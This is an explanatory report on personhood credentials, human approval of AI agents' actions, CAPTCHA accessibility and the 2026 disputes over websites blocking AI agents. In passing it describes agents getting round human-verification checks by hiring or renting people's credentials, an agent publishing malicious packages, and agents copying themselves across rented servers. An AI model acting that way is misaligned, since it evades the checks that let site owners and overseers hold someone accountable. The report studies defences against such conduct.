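Adler and colleagues designed personhood credentials for the first two claims. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that an issuer, such as a government or a company, gives to someone it believes is a real person who hasn't already received one from it. The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break good cryptography, as was the case when the paper appeared. An issuer would therefore need to be able to replace its cryptography quickly if someone found a flaw.

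The proposal has two basic requirements. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, which either expires or requires the holder to prove periodically that they still have it. The holder's activity must also be unlinkable. The holder has a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody can use the credential to connect those pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

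The limit is one credential per issuer, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody has to depend on a single government or company. If the repository accepts credentials from four issuers, Ana could open four accounts. That weakens the limit, but it is still much easier to police four accounts than thousands.

### How a site checks a credential without learning whose it is

In the version that Adler and colleagues sketch, Ana enrols once and can then use the credential at any site that accepts it:

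1. Ana's phone creates two linked keys, one private and one public. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before and adds her public key to its list of valid keys. The private key stays with her.
2. The repository asks for proof that she is a person.
3. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the repository of a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The repository doesn't learn which one.
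4. Her phone also computes a nullifier, a number that depends on her credential and on the repository's identity.
5. The repository checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its records. If the number is new, the repository opens an account and stores it. If not, Ana has already used her credential there.

If $k$ is the secret part of the credential and $s$ identifies the site, the nullifier is

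$$n = f(k, s)$$

where $f$ is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The same person at the same site always produces the same $n$, so Ana can't sign up twice. At a bank she would produce a different number, and the bank and the repository couldn't tell that the two belong together. A Privacy Pass token, by contrast, shows only that somebody passed a check, so it can't stop one person from collecting many.

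This much privacy complicates the loss of a phone, because an issuer that hasn't recorded which key belongs to Ana doesn't know which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or short expiry dates so that a lost credential soon stops working. But a replacement credential with a new secret would produce new nullifiers, so a banned user could return with a clean record. The issuer would have to carry the old pseudonyms over or accept that bans last only as long as credentials do.

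### Eye scans, documents and vouching

The cryptography can't tell whether the issuer enrolled the same person twice. Issuers have three main ways to prevent this.

The first method is to measure part of the body and compare it with the records of earlier applicants. World, formerly Worldcoin, does this by scanning the iris with a device called the Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the company's figure of about 17.9 million sign-ups as of April, roughly three times the 6 million it announced in July 2024. Only about 1.1 million were in North America, so an American site that required a World ID would turn away nearly all its visitors. World's co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, where several of the personhood paper's authors worked, although the paper says it endorses no particular system.

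Regulators have objected to the scans. Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same in May, finding the collection unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025 Brazil's authority told the company to stop paying people for scans, because payment could undermine free consent. Some governments have since lifted their restrictions.

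The second way is to build on government documents. An issuer can record that somebody has used a passport number to enrol without recording which credential that person received. Far more people could enrol this way. *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports 105 million online Social Security accounts, with identity checks by Login.gov and ID.me central to access. *Indonesia's IKD digital ID passes 20.5M users* (Liang, 2026) reports that about a tenth of the 208 million citizens registered for electronic ID use the country's digital identity programme. Both systems establish who someone is, so neither is a personhood credential. An issuer or a digital identity wallet on the user's phone would still have to turn the document into an anonymous proof. British Columbia already issues something similar.

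Relying on documents also gives governments more control, since a state could refuse credentials to a group of citizens it dislikes. People with two nationalities might get two credentials. If an issuer accepts photographs of documents, it could be fooled, because AI can produce a convincing picture of a person holding a false document.

The third way is for existing members to vouch for new ones. This doesn't need a scanner or a government, but someone with separate circles of friends can join once through each. Vouching schemes have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one such scheme, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

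### Lending a credential to an agent

World launched AgentKit in March 2026 to let verified people delegate their World ID to an agent. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the agent can then show websites that a unique human is behind it. World argues that limits per person will make more sense than limits per agent, because agents can multiply while the number of people stays finite. If Ana runs 50 agents, a ticket seller could limit them to four tickets in total, the same as her own allowance.

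An agent with a delegated World ID supports the first two claims but not the third. Ana may have set up the delegation in March and forgotten about it by June. *Verified Human Root* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording that a verified human is at the start of an agent's chain of delegation. That would help trace responsibility, but the proposal is one person's draft.

A human's authorisation doesn't make an agent safe either. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Any of them could pass an iris scan and authorise the first agent. Adler and colleagues propose letting sites refuse further agents from a person who doesn't deal with harm their agent causes. This would matter much less to someone who plans to act only once than to someone who wants to keep using the site.

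### Credentials for sale and humans for hire

The main weakness of these schemes is that someone other than the holder can use a genuine credential. People might sell or rent their credentials, or lose them to a thief, an abusive partner or an employer who takes workers' phones. Regular checks that the original holder is still present help against theft, but do little against a seller who willingly turns up for each check or a victim who is forced to.

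World may have made people more tempted to sell their credentials by offering cryptocurrency to those who had their eyes scanned (an offer described in Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). Someone who enrolled for the money and never uses the credential loses little by renting it out. World is now winding down its use of these rewards to grow and is turning to charging businesses for verification, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*.

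An agent can also hire a person directly. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents find and book people through MCP or an API. It advertises them for errands such as collecting parcels and attending meetings, but agents could hire people for other tasks in the same way. An interface built for agents removes much of the work that GPT-4's testers did by hand on TaskRabbit. An ownerless agent that can't enrol anywhere itself has a reason to pay somebody who can.

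Still, allowing only one account per person restricts what each rented credential can do. Suppose a repository allows five packages per account, and an operator wants to publish 5,000 malicious ones. The operator needs 1,000 accounts, which cost $50 at 5 cents each. If every account also needs a different person's credential, and renting one costs $20, the credentials cost $20,000. The operator also has to recruit 1,000 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. When the repository closes an account, it can keep the nullifier so that the same credential can't open another.

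Requiring proof of a human works only if the site limits how many accounts each credential can verify. Without a limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people verify accounts all day and pass them to bots. CAPTCHA-solving businesses already work this way.

A limit of one account per person does much less to stop an agent that needs only one account. The self-funding agent in the earlier example, which saves $6 a day, could rent a $20 credential after saving for four days. The pseudonyms protect privacy because nobody can link them across sites. But this also means that a credential banned by the repository still works at every other site, and the repository can't identify it to them. A single rented credential might open one account on each of a thousand services. The cap limits the damage at any one site, which is what the site's owner cares about most,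 but it protects the internet as a whole less well.

Adler and colleagues defend the cap with the example of a dating site. Someone can still use an AI to deceive people through a verified profile, but one profile reaches fewer victims than a hundred running in parallel. This argument holds for fraud that depends on volume, but not for software publishing, where a single malicious package can reach thousands of computers.

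### Would proof of personhood spread to everything?

Privacy advocates worry more about later uses of such a system than about the first. Cloudflare warns that, besides the approved devices mentioned earlier, a site might come to demand proof of an Apple or Google account. World's app shows that expanding from proof of humanity to proof of other attributes would be a small step. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), the app offers a Proof of Human, which requires an Orb, alongside proofs of attributes such as age and nationality.

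A site that only needed to know that Ana was human could then ask for her nationality too. She would probably agree if refusing meant losing access. The proof would still hide her name, but the site wouldn't need her name to discriminate by nationality.

Requiring proof of a human also poses a problem for free speech, because readers may come to dismiss anything from an unverified account as the work of a bot. An anonymous dissident would then have to obtain a credential, possibly from the government they criticise, or lose credibility. Cryptography can prevent the issuer from tracing posts, but it doesn't help people who are refused a credential or who don't trust the mathematics.

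Cloudflare replies that the likely alternatives are fingerprinting and compulsory accounts. Adler and colleagues fear that institutions under pressure will link people's legal identities to a full record of what they do online. An anonymous proof is better than any of these.

But the reply depends on sites using anonymous proofs instead of the other methods. A site could ask for the proof and still fingerprint browsers, since the fingerprint helps it sell advertising as well as stop bots. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that personhood credentials don't prevent that kind of tracking. The proofs would therefore improve privacy only if browsers or the law restricted fingerprinting, or if sites dropped older checks when they adopted the new one.

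Cloudflare proposes a limit on proof requirements, which is that anyone, anywhere, should still be able to reach the web with a device and browser they built themselves and any operating system. A site that accepted only World ID would be hard to reconcile with this limit, because users need an Orb to enrol and an app from Apple's or Google's store. Accepting several issuers would help, and so would asking for proof only before consequential actions, as suggested earlier. A government could still require proof for more actions, but it would have to add each one openly.

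### When should a person have to approve?

Live approval concerns the third claim. The service tells the account holder what the agent is about to do, and the agent has to wait until the holder confirms it, perhaps with a fingerprint on their phone. Axios reports that Okta, which makes login software, and Vercel, a hosting company, are working with World on tools to verify that a human approved an AI system's action.

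Requiring proof of a human helps only if the approval comes from someone with a reason to refuse. A stranger paid a few cents to confirm requests is a real human acting in real time, but knows nothing about the package and loses nothing if it is malicious. Sites should ask the person who opened the account, or a named colleague, and hold that person responsible for the result. Each approval should cover only one specific action, as in Charles's implementation of Poppy.

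People often approve things without much thought. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, the researchers Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Some users may have read the certificate warning and judged it a false alarm, as many are, but people also learn to ignore warnings that are often false. People may also give in to repeated requests. In 2022 an attacker with a stolen password kept sending an Uber contractor login requests until the contractor accepted one. An agent could easily be that persistent, so a service should lock the action after one or two refusals.

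These cases suggest that human approval should be required only rarely. If each approval takes 30 seconds, a maintainer who publishes once a week spends 26 minutes a year on approvals. A project that publishes 20 times a day would spend ten minutes a day on them, and after a month hardly anyone would be reading the requests.

| Action | When to require live approval |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching or posting a comment | Never |
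| Publishing a software package | The first release from a new account, a change in who may publish, or a release that runs new code on installation |
| Renting computing capacity | When an account first passes a spending ceiling, and when it raises the ceiling |
| Delegating authority to an agent | At the start, and again when the permission expires |

The case for approval is strongest for packages, because a bad release can reach other people's computers before anyone can undo it, as happened with Cline. Approval would also have hindered the Mythos 5 agent on PyPI. It had no account holder to ask, so it would have had to find someone willing to open the account and approve the release, and it couldn't even pay for a phone number.

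Human approval is harder to require for computing because companies rent and release machines automatically all day. A person could approve a daily spending limit of, say, $1,000 and let software rent machines freely below it. This would interrupt an agent that was starting hundreds of copies of itself on one account, or one that had misread its budget. It would miss an agent that spends $24 a day, and a limit low enough to catch that agent would also interrupt students who rent small servers. Live approval is therefore more suitable for large purchases, with the periodic customer checks discussed earlier covering small ones.

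## Who is shut out when access gets harder?

A request for live approval works only if the account holder can notice it, understand it and answer in time. Other obstacles require visitors to have certain senses, documents or equipment, so they can block people who lack these as well as AI agents.

### Pictures, sounds and puzzles

Blind people usually use the web through a screen reader, software that turns a page into speech or braille. A screen reader can't interpret a picture, so a page's author is supposed to attach a written description to each one. But a description that gave the answer to a CAPTCHA would let programs pass it too. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, adds that many people with low vision or dyslexia can't read the distorted letters. People who don't read English can't pass tests written in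 it.

The usual alternative to a visual CAPTCHA is a recording of spoken words or numbers over background noise. Listeners can't study a sound as they would a still picture, so they have to replay the recording if they miss a word. Many audio CAPTCHAs have no pause or rewind button, and some play a new test instead of repeating the first. A screen reader's speech can also drown out the recording.

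Deaf-blind people can use neither version. They are a small group, but a site with many blind users will have some deaf-blind users. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from July and August 2026, 115 of 1,780 respondents were both blind and deaf or hard of hearing.

Tests that replace perception with reasoning cause trouble for a different group of people. A simple sum can stop someone with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic. A W3C list from 2014 includes time limits, procedures with several steps and buttons whose purpose is unclear among the problems for people with cognitive disabilities. The list appears in a message from Sajka, an editor of the later note.

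Screen reader users have complained about CAPTCHAs for years. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, from the winter of 2023–24, covers 1,539 people who were asked which website features gave them the most trouble. CAPTCHAs came first by a clear margin, and the ranking had barely changed in 14 years.

Fewer studies measure how often people fail. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) tested Google's reCAPTCHA on 50 people, 20 of them with impaired vision. Participants without a visual impairment passed on 82.5 percent of attempts and took 13.3 seconds on average. Those with impaired vision passed on 70.6 percent of attempts and took 14.5 seconds with glasses, but passed on 48.4 percent and took 20 seconds without them. They could still see the pictures, so the results are weak evidence about blind users. The paper also promotes a rival test, which needs a thermal camera that few people own.

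Audio tests can take far longer. In *When Being Wrong Is Right* (2026), 50 people tried 11 kinds of CAPTCHA, and a combination of the paper's new audio designs took a median of 81.7 seconds. If a site gave sighted visitors a checkbox and blind visitors this test, the blind visitors would need much more time to get through.

### How much time do CAPTCHAs take?

*Dazed & Confused*, the 13-month study of reCAPTCHA v2, provides the best measurement of ordinary use. It ran the test on a real page at the University of California, Irvine, where people opened computing accounts and reset passwords. The 3,625 identified participants, nearly all students, didn't know about the study until afterwards. The average time across 9,141 valid records was 3.53 seconds. The researchers assumed that the fastest 80 percent had only ticked a box, which gave averages of 1.85 seconds for the box and 10.3 seconds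 when pictures followed.

They then estimated that people worldwide had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA. Version 2 accounted for 322 million of these hours, assuming 100 million tests a day for nine years at 3.53 seconds each. The older distorted-text version accounted for the other 497 million, assuming the same number of tests a day for five years at 9.8 seconds each. The researchers took the figure of 100 million a day from a 2010 Google FAQ and kept it constant.

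They regard the total as a lower bound, which is plausible because use has probably grown and students solve the tests quickly. But nobody outside Google knows the real number of tests, so the total is only a rough estimate. W3C cites a Cloudflare estimate of 32 seconds per CAPTCHA. At that speed, 100 million daily tests would take about 890,000 hours a day, compared with 98,000 at the students' speed.

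The Irvine averages also show little about people who struggle with the tests. The timings cover only tests that someone eventually passed, and the researchers removed 28 records of more than a minute. They broke the results down by subject and year of study, but not by disability.

### People who look like programs

W3C prefers background scoring because it spares most visitors a test. The scoring fails when a disabled person's way of using a computer resembles automation. W3C reports that reCAPTCHA v2 has shown picture tests to people who navigate by keyboard, as many screen reader users do. Some who asked for the audio version got only a message that their computer or network might be sending automated queries. W3C's own trials on Google's test page mostly succeeded, so the problem doesn't affect every visit.

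People who control a computer with a switch probably face a similar risk. Software typically highlights the items on a screen one by one, and the user presses the switch when it reaches the right one. This produces unusually regular timing and no natural mouse movement. One of the experimental detectors described earlier took its examples of human behaviour from 56 students, who may well have included no switch users.

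Equipment checks, such as the approved-device requirement that Cloudflare warns about, exclude people with old or unusual hardware, whatever their abilities. A computing puzzle is less of a barrier because it doesn't require sight or hearing, but it can take a long time on a slow machine. Anubis, the puzzle software discussed earlier, also requires JavaScript, but 99.7 percent of respondents to WebAIM's 2026 survey had it enabled.

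People who use a VPN or another privacy service often share an IP address with other customers, so one customer's abuse can get all of them blocked. Cloudflare notes that some people don't know their connection passes through a proxy, so telling them to turn it off doesn't help. According to W3C, browsing in private mode or refusing cookies can also trigger a picture test. A blind person may therefore have to choose between privacy and access to the site.

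### People without usable papers

Know-your-customer checks often involve photographing an identity document, which is hard to do without seeing the camera's screen. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about identity checks, mainly for American government services, and analysed 219 Reddit posts. One participant lost access to a Social Security account because the system rejected every photograph without a usable explanation. Another had to start again each time they left the page to fetch an emailed code, and each restart generated a new code.

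Some workarounds for these problems weakened security. At a Social Security office, a participant had to say their Social Security number aloud to a companion because the terminal had no braille or raised buttons. Oommen and Sharma argue that an inaccessible check can expose the information it is meant to protect. The study shows how such failures happen, but it includes too few interviews to show how common they are.

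Better camera software can't help someone who has no identity document. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity. Others have papers that are out of date or carry a former name. A service could let them apply in person, but that excludes people who can't travel. According to figures Oommen and Sharma cite, in 35 US states more than a tenth of older people live over 45 miles from a Social Security office.

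Biometric checks, like document checks, can shut people out. W3C notes that some people have no fingers and that scanners can't reliably read some older people's fingerprints. For this reason, European and American public procurement standards don't accept a system that relies on a single biometric.

### What accessibility rules require

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains the main rule on logins in version 2.2. A site can't make people solve, remember or copy out something to log in unless it offers another method or a way to help, such as letting a password manager fill in the password. It may, however, ask them to recognise objects or something they supplied. *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)* describes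 a stricter rule without those two exceptions.

| The only way to log in | Level AA | Level AAA |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out distorted letters | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Pick the pictures that contain a car | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Recognise a picture the user once uploaded | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Enter a password that a password manager can fill in | Allowed | Allowed |

Laws usually adopt level AA, so they allow picture grids, a type of test that programs already solve well. Whitted points out in *Accessible Authentication (Minimum)* that the rule also covers only existing users who log in, not people creating an account, which is where sites most want to stop agents.

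A separate WCAG rule covers CAPTCHAs wherever they appear. A site must label the CAPTCHA in text and offer versions that use different senses. One picture version and one audio version would normally satisfy the rule, even though a deaf-blind visitor could use neither.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to online shops, consumer banking and several other services. Online shops must make their identification, security and payment functions perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are also WCAG's four principles. The Act doesn't mention CAPTCHAs, but this requirement isn't limited to logins, so it probably covers a CAPTCHA at sign-up. Service companies are exempt if they have fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in either annual turnover or assets. Larger companies can argue that meeting a requirement would be a disproportionate burden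 or fundamentally alter the service, but they must document their reasons.

### When the agent is the assistive technology

W3C defines assistive technology as hardware or software that meets disabled users' needs beyond what a mainstream browser provides. An AI agent that finds and fills in a form for a blind person could fit this definition. Somebody else might use the same agent only for convenience, and a website can't tell which person sent it.

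Many disabled people already use AI for tasks like these. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 40.6 percent of respondents said they commonly used it for guidance with an online task, though this could mean asking a chatbot which button to press. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled AI users and 665 others. Most said AI made their lives easier, but some had trouble completing automated job assessments with their assistive technology. The survey left out people who don't use AI, so it can't measure how many disabled people rely on it.

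TetraLogical, an accessibility consultancy, asks in *Accessibility and the agentic web* (2025) why anyone who struggles with a shop's website would use it if an agent could do the shopping. But the shopping assistant it describes can't complete a checkout, a limit TetraLogical considers reasonable for security. A blind customer would still have to complete the checkout without the agent, including any CAPTCHA.

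Agents have been unreliable helpers so far. For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues gave eight blind people a desktop agent for three weeks and recorded 1,258 commands. GPT-5 fully completed 52.5 percent of them and partly completed about another third. The commands were for tasks in programs such as Word and Excel. Newer models would probably do better. Some participants did not let the agent handle banking or passwords, where websites put most of their checks.

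An agent's mistakes are also harder to catch for users who can't see the screen. *Morae* (2025) followed four blind or low-vision people who used a web agent for a week. When asked to put the cheapest sweetened sparkling water in a basket, the agent picked one of several options without asking which the user preferred. An agent that pauses for such choices would serve its user better and be less likely to act outside the user's control.

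Marro and colleagues argue that blocking all agents undermines accessibility tools. The argument is sound, but the size of the harm is unknown because they don't measure how many people lose access, and WebAIM didn't ask survey respondents whether a site had ever blocked their AI.

A site can't make up for an inaccessible page by offering an interface for agents. In *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People*, Zong and Elavsky (2026) explain that screen reader users need headings and labelled regions to move around a page, whereas llms.txt offers plain text for a model to process whole. They fear that companies will treat "machine-readable" as meaning "accessible". In WebAIM's 2026 survey of screen reader users, 83.9 percent thought better websites would improve accessibility more than better assistive technology would.

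### Would the remedies let unwanted agents back in?

An audio alternative to a visual puzzle often gives automated agents an easier way in. *Dazed & Confused* cites a 2017 program that solved reCAPTCHA's audio tests 85 percent of the time, in about five seconds each. A site with several routes is only as well protected as the easiest one, so adding a second puzzle is a poor way to help people who can't solve the first. An emailed link is easier for many disabled people, but also for any agent with an email address. W3C suggests limiting what new accounts can do, for example to three ticket searches a day. This slows unwanted agents without testing anyone's sight or hearing.

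Background checks alone don't restore access, because a site still has to decide what to do with a doubtful score. If it shows a picture test, it shuts out the same people as before. If it trusts visitors who never move a mouse, it also admits agents that don't use one. Holding a doubtful visitor's first post for a moderator avoids both problems, but it takes staff time and delays the post.

Anonymous tokens save people from repeating a test, which is most helpful to those who find it slow. The first test is no easier, so it still needs an accessible version, and an agent that passes that version gets tokens too.

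Registering users of assistive agents as disabled could protect those agents, but W3C says disabled people and their organisations usually oppose such schemes strongly because of the stigma and loss of privacy. Registration would also create a valuable credential that others could borrow or buy.

Registering the agent's provider is better because the user needn't disclose a disability. The provider could sign its agents' requests, and a site could admit them with narrow permissions. But people without disabilities would use the same agents, including some who meant harm, so the site would have to admit any agent on those terms. It would also need to admit small providers, because a research prototype with eight users could never meet a traffic requirement like the one for Cloudflare's list.

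### A device you built yourself

Cloudflare proposes that proof requirements should still let people reach the web with a homemade device and browser. This limit can also be used to judge particular measures. If manufacturers' certificates become the only workable evidence, Cloudflare says, "we should stop".

Cloudflare's own 2021 proposal would fail this test if a site offered no other way in. Visitors would prove they have a hardware security key from a trusted manufacturer. W3C liked the scheme because disabled people could choose a key that suited them. But someone who built their own key would have no manufacturer to vouch for it.

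Anubis does better because any computer can solve its puzzle and no company has to approve the device, although a homemade browser would have to run JavaScript. A site could pass the test more convincingly by offering a login to people whose browser can't run the puzzle or whose device is too slow.

A measure can pass Cloudflare's test and still be inaccessible, as with a picture CAPTCHA that works on a homemade computer but stops a blind person. The test also rules out any defence that depends on recognising approved software, because the operator of an unwanted agent can build a browser too. A site that accepts unfamiliar browsers has to protect itself mainly by limiting what their users can do.

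## What does blocking agents cost, and who gains?

In autumn 2026, several large American companies blocked agents from their sites entirely rather than limiting what the agents could do there. Many of these agents were doing tasks for the companies' own customers, so the blocks affected people who wanted to use the sites.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

Amazon's block attracted the most attention. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse from its online shop. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that people who sent Muse to shop there got a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent" and Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse, but Meta had declined.

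Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to store customers' login details. Amazon also alleged that Muse scraped account data and showed customers products without using their shopping histories. Meta had already said that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because these go into secure storage and the agent can use them without reading them. Both companies could be right about the passwords, since someone other than Amazon or the customer is still storing them even if Muse can't read them.

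Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October report by The Verge on several other companies. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed they were keeping agents out of customers' accounts because of security concerns. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme.

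Yelp doesn't object to agents in general. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026) calls its policy "a price list, not a principle". Since August, people have been able to book a table through Yelp without leaving ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026).

Other blocks may be accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, distinguishes agents that a company blocks on purpose from agents that its software mistakes for scrapers. Some users reported that agents could no longer use Cars.com or Amtrak. The Verge suggested that companies might be blocking them quietly, but users would see the same result from an overly strict bot filter. An accidental block is worse for a company in one respect, because the company may be losing customers without knowing it.

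### What agents cost a website

Cloudflare argues that websites bear nearly all the costs of the 14 problems in its position paper. Rijo's examples are disputed orders, abused passwords and lost advertising.

Suppose a customer asks an agent for a cheap printer, and the agent orders one that doesn't work with the customer's computer. The customer tells the bank that they never ordered it. The shop has already sent the printer, and its records show only a valid login. The shop's fraud checks are less helpful than usual because they are designed for people visiting directly.

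Agents harm advertising in two ways. A free news site earns money when people see the adverts beside an article, so it earns nothing if an agent reads the article and passes on a summary. A shop that sells advertising space may also count views of adverts that no person saw. Amazon made this complaint about Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Amazon said it had to filter out the false views at considerable cost.

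Agents can also increase the load on a server. Cloudflare points out that they run around the clock, work in parallel and "put up with friction no person would". Many sites plan their capacity assuming that visitors get tired or give up.

The size of these costs is uncertain. Cloudflare expects that agents may soon account for more traffic than people, but gives no figure for their current share. The overloads at Duke's library and other sites described earlier came from scrapers, and an agent buying one printer strains a server far less. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) cites an estimate by OpenAI's economists that ChatGPT receives about 50 million shopping-related queries a day. These include requests for advice, so the figure doesn't show how many shop visits or sales resulted.

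News publishers are responding mainly to crawlers that collect their articles for AI companies. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reported in June that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only those on an approved list. The publishers therefore don't have to find and name every new bot, but they also block harmless new ones they haven't yet approved.

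A publisher that blocks AI services protects its articles but risks losing visits to its site. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, note that AI can reduce demand for news but can also help people discover a publisher and visit its site.

### Can a site refuse an agent that its customer sent?

The main legal test in the United States is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to have Comet signal when an agent was active, although such a signal would have let Amazon block the agent.

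Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

The district court thought the case was close, but in March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

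On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's computer. Amazon's claim under California law was therefore also unlikely to succeed.

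The court also considered the public interest and said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Civil liberties groups had asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). They had good reason to be concerned, because the CFAA is primarily a criminal law and a broad definition of access could expose people to prosecution as well as lawsuits.

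Amazon then asked all the circuit's judges to reconsider the ruling (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

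The August ruling concerned a temporary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the facts then available. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the reasoning applies to agents running on a shopper's own machine, and that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

Manic (2026) writes in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because the CFAA "was gone" and Muse had no name to list in robots.txt. But Cloudflare includes Muse among the agents that control a computer or browser in the cloud. If Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly, Amazon has a CFAA argument that it lacked against Perplexity, though a court might still decide that the user is accessing the site.

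A customer's permission doesn't necessarily replace the site's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's members had willingly shared their login details with the company. In August the court distinguished that case from Perplexity's but did not overturn the 2016 ruling.

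Chaffer suggests that an agent should act for the user who delegated to it, but only where the site permits. I can let a friend spend my money, but I can't make a shop serve that friend. It is harder to say whether a very large shop should be free to refuse for any reason.

A customer who sends a forbidden agent may also be breaking a contract with Amazon, even if the agent's maker never signed one, because customers agree to the Conditions of Use, as Amazon pointed out in its pop-up. But Amazon can use its own software to block an agent without winning a lawsuit. It blocked Muse less than seven weeks after the August ruling.

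### What does a block cost?

Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that a site that turns away an agent also turns away the customer behind it. That is true only of customers who don't come back and buy in person. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $m$ be the shop's profit on an order and $d$ the average cost of disputes and other problems when an agent places it. Let $a$ be the extra advertising income when the customer shops in person, and $r$ the share of blocked customers who do so. Blocking is more profitable when

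$$r(m+a) > m-d$$

or, rearranged,

$$r > \frac{m-d}{m+a}$$

Suppose the profit on an order is $5, the average cost of an agent's mistakes is $1 and advertising adds $1. Blocking then pays if more than two thirds of the customers come back. If advertising adds $3, the threshold falls to half. These figures are invented, and the model ignores the cost of building and maintaining the block.

A shop with loyal customers and a large advertising business would therefore lose less money by blocking agents than a small shop that people discover through them. This fits what happened in the autumn, when Amazon blocked Muse, while Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy formed partnerships with Meta, and Shopify opened its network of shops to agents. But the companies may have had other reasons for these choices, and there are no good public figures for sales lost to blocking.

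Blocking agents also has engineering costs. In court, Amazon presented evidence that its employees had spent many hours building tools to block Comet and detect its later visits. The district court accepted that this work cost significantly more than $5,000, but that is a low threshold for a company of Amazon's size and gives little indication of the total. The work may also never end. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity responded to Amazon's first successful block by deliberately changing the name that the Assistant gave.

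The immediate effect on users is a failed task. Someone can usually buy their own train ticket when an agent can't, but a disabled person who relies on the agent may have to ask another person for help.

Researchers and archivists can lose access because of disputes they have no part in. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some news outlets had blocked the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, because they feared AI companies would use it to obtain their articles. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says it has controls against bulk copying and was in talks to regain access. Publishers can preserve their own articles, but an independent copy shows whether they changed one after publication.

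The digital-rights group EFF, which also submitted a brief in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, notes that journalists and researchers use automated access to find security flaws and investigate discrimination. Longpre writes in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* that accessibility tools and security monitoring also depend on crawlers. Few of these projects can pay for access as an AI company might. The harm from blocking them is hard to measure because nobody can count the discoveries researchers would have made with better access.

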